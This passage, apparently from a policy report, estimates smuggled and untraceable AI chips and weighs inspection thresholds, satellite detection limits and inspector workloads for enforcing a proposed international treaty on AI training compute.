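Koopmanschap and Barten treat their guess of about a million untraceable chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is uncertain because it comes from subtracting one large estimate from another. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated its estimate of unnamed owners' holdings by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the limit itself. The figures also date from the end of 2025, and the world's stock has roughly doubled since. If the untraceable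 share has stayed the same, about 2 million chips would now be untraceable.

Estimates of smuggled capacity are similar in size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing and scaled the sum up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

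Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the capacity in the reported diversions. Epoch AI estimates that the first, the Supermicro indictment, involves about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. This is well above an earlier estimate of 60,000, based on a price of $40,000 per chip, because Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s. The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved either case in court, and the Megaspeed chips may not be in China.

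Estimating total smuggling from the known cases depends on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are lower but overlap. CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its gray-market model from CNAS.

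Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the same number of chips per dollar as in the Supermicro case. Since this covers only one route, it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand.

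Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing capacity but roughly a third of China's, so American inspectors would have the most trouble in China, the country they most want to check. Chinese owners might still register these chips, especially if the treaty ruled out American penalties. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so registering them would not mean admitting to a crime there. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored sites.

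### How long a banned run would take

The danger from hidden chips depends on how quickly they could complete a banned run. At the speed that MIRI's draft assumes, half the H100's 8-bit rating, the time is:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of H100s × 0.99 × 10¹⁵)

By this calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and 10,000 would take 28 hours, as stated earlier. Someone who collected 1.5% of the estimated smuggled capacity at one site could therefore pass the ceiling in little more than a day.

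The two-year figure for 16 H100s applies only to a model trained from scratch. The draft also bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ operations when the model is older than the agreement, and 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. This violation may be more tempting, because the owner of an exempt cluster could start with an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

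### What inspectors can find from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The main reason is that a site of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building can be as small as 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers on a small building stands out in satellite images.

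At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for identifying smaller sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts is unusual, although American cryptocurrency mines can look similar and average about 75 megawatts each. A load of 0.1 megawatts is similar to that of millions of ordinary businesses.

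Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is based on a single open-source analysis. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample apparently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method might work down to 4,000 H100-equivalents or fail at 9,000. Intelligence agencies may also have better tools than those described in public.

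Concealment makes the estimate less favorable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

Satellites alone can't enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, just too small for satellites to detect, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, 300 times the limit. For sites that satellites would miss, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on sales records, interviews, informants and monitoring of the black market. If those fail, such a site could go unnoticed for years.

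### Why the total for gaming cards is misleading

All gaming cards together have a rated capacity of about 18 million H100-equivalents, enough on paper for 1,800 clusters of 10,000 each. To build one such cluster, a state would have to gather about 24,000 RTX 5090s if capacity is measured by TPP, or about 47,000 if measured by the cards' slower speed with 32-bit running totals.

The cards would then work together poorly. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80. The largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), so a single copy needs at least 32 gaming cards or 13 H100s. Splitting a model across more chips requires them to exchange more data, and the RTX 5090 lacks the fast direct links that Nvidia builds into its server accelerators. Progress in distributed training, which spreads one run across weakly connected machines,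 makes this limitation less reassuring.

Power use is another obstacle to replacing accelerators with gaming cards. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so 47,000 of them would draw 27 megawatts before cooling, compared with 7 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. A gaming-card site of that size would be easier to find than the accelerator site it replaced.

These obstacles matter less for a smaller cluster. Matching the practical training speed of 1,000 H100s takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s, which cost $9.4 million at the launch price and draw 2.7 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. At half speed, they could pass 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, although slow links between the cards would probably make it take longer. A seller would notice an order that large, since it would be between 1% and 2% of a quarter's estimated shipments of the card, so a record of large sales could reveal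 the cluster before anyone built it.

### Capacity covered per inspector-day

A fair comparison of the per-chip thresholds needs the same inspection standard for each. The estimate below uses random checks of the register, weighted by capacity, with a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 H100-equivalents are missing. This takes about 3,000 checks for every million H100-equivalents on the register. It assumes that:

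- an inspector can check ten accelerators a day in data centers, but only one graphics card a day elsewhere;
- 1% of registered accelerators and 10% of registered cards are not where the register says;
- tracing each missing chip takes five more days.

For each million H100-equivalents, the work is then:

accelerators: 3,000 × (0.1 + 0.01 × 5) = 450 days

graphics cards: 3,000 × (1 + 0.1 × 5) = 4,500 days

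| Step | Capacity added to the register (million H100-equivalents) | Added inspector-days a year | H100-equivalents per inspector-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line, at 21,000 | 26.5 | 12,000 | 2,200 |
| 21,000 to 4,800 | 12.9 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 4,800 to 2,400 | 3.8 | 14,000 | 270 |
| 2,400 to 1,600 | 2.9 | 12,000 | 240 |
| 1,600 to every card | 6.3 | 28,000 | 220 |

The capacity column leaves out undeclared chips, and the work column leaves out the staff who would process the records. Including those staff would make the last row look even worse, because most of the records concern ordinary gaming cards.

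The capacity added per day of inspection work drops most when the threshold goes below 4,800, where graphics cards begin to account for nearly all of the added work. At 4,800, the RTX 4090s, RTX 5090s and fastest workstation cards already make up about half of the work in the second row but only a tenth of its capacity. If the treaty exempted them, that step would add 2,200 H100-equivalents per day of work, the same as the first step.

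Under the cluster threshold, inspectors visit whole sites. The next table assumes, as before, 24 person-days per site each year. The ranges come from the two assumptions about how quickly sites become more common as they get smaller, and do not include the 20% allowance for error in the world total.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Inspector-days a year | H100-equivalents per inspector-day |
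|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | 60–73 | 20–27 | 1,400–1,800 | about 14,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 270–340 | 8–10 | 6,600–8,100 | about 1,200 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,100–2,000 | 3.3–5.7 | 26,000–49,000 | about 120 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4,400–12,200 | 1.3–3.4 | 105,000–293,000 | about 12 |
| 16 to 100 | 11,700–46,000 | 0.5–1.7 | 280,000–1.1 million | about 1.6 |

Each site takes the same effort to inspect, so the capacity monitored per inspector-day falls about tenfold when sites are ten times smaller. This is one of the firmer results here because it holds under both assumptions about the number of small sites. Under MIRI's rule, inspectors would monitor an average of only 27 to 95 H100-equivalents per inspector-day across all covered sites. Moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared facilities, as the draft requires, would raise the average to between 560 and 1,000.

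The two tables measure different work, because a site visit can also examine what the chips are doing. An inspector-day spent at a cluster of 50 H100s therefore gives better information than one spent looking for a gaming card, though it covers less capacity. But where sites are small, sampling the register gives some assurance about far more capacity than visits can.

### A tiered scheme

These returns suggest dividing the duties by cluster size. Inspectors could visit every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents four times a year. Owners of smaller clusters would register their accelerators and top workstation cards, and inspectors would check a random sample. Gaming cards would need no registration, but sellers would report bulk sales.

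A sale could count as bulk when one buyer's purchases over a year passed MIRI's cluster threshold, which is 38 RTX 5090s or 107 RTX 5070s. Shops and PC makers would be exempt as buyers because they would report their own large sales. If 2% of the 47 million cards shipped each year went to bulk buyers, in lots averaging 200, sellers would file about 4,700 reports. The 2% share and the lot size are illustrative, since no public count of bulk sales exists. Sending two inspectors to a quarter of these buyers for a day each would take about 2,400 inspector-days.

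| Part of the scheme | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|
| Visits to sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents | 34,000–58,000 |
| Random checks of accelerators elsewhere, one a day | 6,000–16,000 |
| Random checks of the fastest workstation cards | 1,300 |
| Visits to bulk buyers of gaming cards | 2,400 |
| Total | 44,000–78,000 |

If each inspector works 120 field days a year, the tiered scheme would need about 370 to 650 inspectors. MIRI's rule would need 3,500 to 12,200 if small clusters stayed where they were, and 320 to 590 once they had been consolidated. The tiered scheme would therefore need about as many inspectors as MIRI's rule after consolidation, without moving hundreds of thousands of chips out of universities and small firms. Replacing the bulk-sale reports with a register of every graphics card would add nearly 60,000 days a year.

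The weakness is in the smaller clusters, which hold 1.8 million to 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would know about them but would rarely see what they were running. A registered cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and an inspector who arrived afterward would still find every chip in its rack. With that ceiling, the treaty would have to consolidate these clusters after all or find a reliable way to monitor them remotely.

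A higher ceiling makes the scheme much easier to enforce. The same cluster would need 117 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Under the ban at 10²⁷ that Aguirre and Miotti et al. propose, inspectors could concentrate on sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a smaller site would need over three years to reach the limit. There are about 350 to 400 of these sites, and 70 to 80 inspectors could visit them all four times a year.

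### Where desktop cards fit

The argument for covering powerful desktop cards is strongest for workstation models. An RTX PRO 6000 has about half an H100's rated capacity, runs at full speed when keeping running totals in 32-bit precision, and has more memory than an H100. Sales to businesses also leave better records than sales to households. The tiered estimate shows that registering the fastest workstation cards would add relatively little work, so leaving them out seems hard to justify.

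MIRI's draft counts desktop cards only once someone has gathered enough of them, so monitoring sales is important. Under the draft's commentary, states should monitor sales "in excess of 1 H100-equivalent". If this limit applies to each chip, it misses every desktop card, because none is rated that high. If it applies to the total in a sale, it catches anyone who buys three RTX 5090s. A drafter would need to specify which is meant, and a limit closer to 16 H100-equivalents would catch the buyers who matter without burdening hobbyists.

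Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only accelerators and leave to later research whether consumer chips could undermine an agreement. Accelerators are easier to control. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging, so inspectors can follow new chips from a few factories. Accelerators are also more likely to have the built-in security that monitoring needs. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging. But their design is almost as concentrated, with Nvidia supplying more than nine-tenths of desktop cards, so requiring reports of large sales is feasible even if tracking cards from the factory is not.

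Algorithmic progress is the main reason to expect that a rule limited to accelerators won't last. The computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to published estimates. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues that controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

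To keep the margin that MIRI's threshold gives today, a treaty would have to ensure that an exempt cluster always needed two years to train a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for such a model fell by a factor of 3 a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. It would drop below a single RTX 5090 early in the fourth year. At a factor of 60 a year, it would drop below that level in less than 11 months. The card's limited memory and slower training speed would somewhat delay the need for a limit that low.

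The calculation assumes that progress continues under the treaty. MIRI's draft restricts research partly to prevent that, and Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling to allow for some progress anyway. If the restrictions work, the threshold can stay where it is. If they fail and progress continues at close to the faster rate, registering gaming cards would help only briefly, because inspectors can't see what millions of home computers are doing.

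Small thresholds can also leave enough chips unmonitored to run a finished model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but Barnett points out that a few can run it. A model of 1,000 gigabytes would fit within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that MIRI's cluster threshold allows. The draft permits this because it lets people keep using existing models. If someone released a model that was dangerous to run, the cluster threshold would have to fall sharply, and none of the per-chip thresholds above 1,600 would cover all the hardware that could run it.

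Barnett's own recommendations focus more on where chips go than on which cards count. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large, easily tracked data centers. On the estimates above, this would save more inspection work than any change to the per-chip threshold, because inspecting small sites covers so little capacity per inspector-day. It would also be much easier to do before the chips are sold than afterward.

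### Assumptions that change the ranking

Gaming cards rank last mainly because each check requires a trip. If a secure remote check could confirm a card's location with as little work as an inspector needs to check a server, the work per million H100-equivalents would fall from 4,500 days to about 1,800, most of which would go to tracing missing cards. The lower thresholds would then cover around 560 H100-equivalents per day of work, still less than half the figure for the step to 4,800. The register would also have to become much more accurate before gaming cards could match accelerators on this measure.

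The share of cards that a violator could gather has a larger effect. If every card counts at its rated capacity, lowering the threshold from 1,600 to include every card brings 220 H100-equivalents under monitoring per day, far more than visiting sites between 100 and 1,000. If the cards' capacity is halved to reflect their training speed, that advantage disappears when a violator could gather less than about 11% of them. Gathering even 1% would mean collecting more than 2 million cards, so for now inspectors would do better to visit the small clusters.

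Measuring chips by how well they run trained models would favor a threshold low enough to cover the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that operations per second leave out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness. If each H20 counted as 1.2 H100s, in line with the Institute for Progress's estimate of its speed at this work, the 1.5 million H20s would count as 1.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 224,000. Lowering the threshold from 2,400 to 1,600 would then add about 340 H100-equivalents per day of inspection, more than the previous step. If gaming cards were exempt, it would add nearly as much per day as covering the H100.

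The comparison between the register and site visits depends on the goal quantity, the smallest loss inspectors need to notice. If that were 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could make a tenth as many checks, and every return in the per-chip table would be ten times higher. If it were 100, every return would be ten times lower, and the 4,800 line would take about as much work per unit of capacity as visiting sites between 1,000 and 10,000. The order of the five lines would be the same in both cases.

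Poor compliance doesn't alter that order either, because inspectors sample only the chips that owners declare. It mainly reduces how much capacity a low threshold brings under monitoring. If 60% of covered card capacity went undeclared instead of 30%, a rule covering every card would leave about 12 million H100-equivalents unmonitored. That is nearly as much as a threshold of 1,600 would leave at the 30% rate, and the rule covering every card would need a register three times as long.
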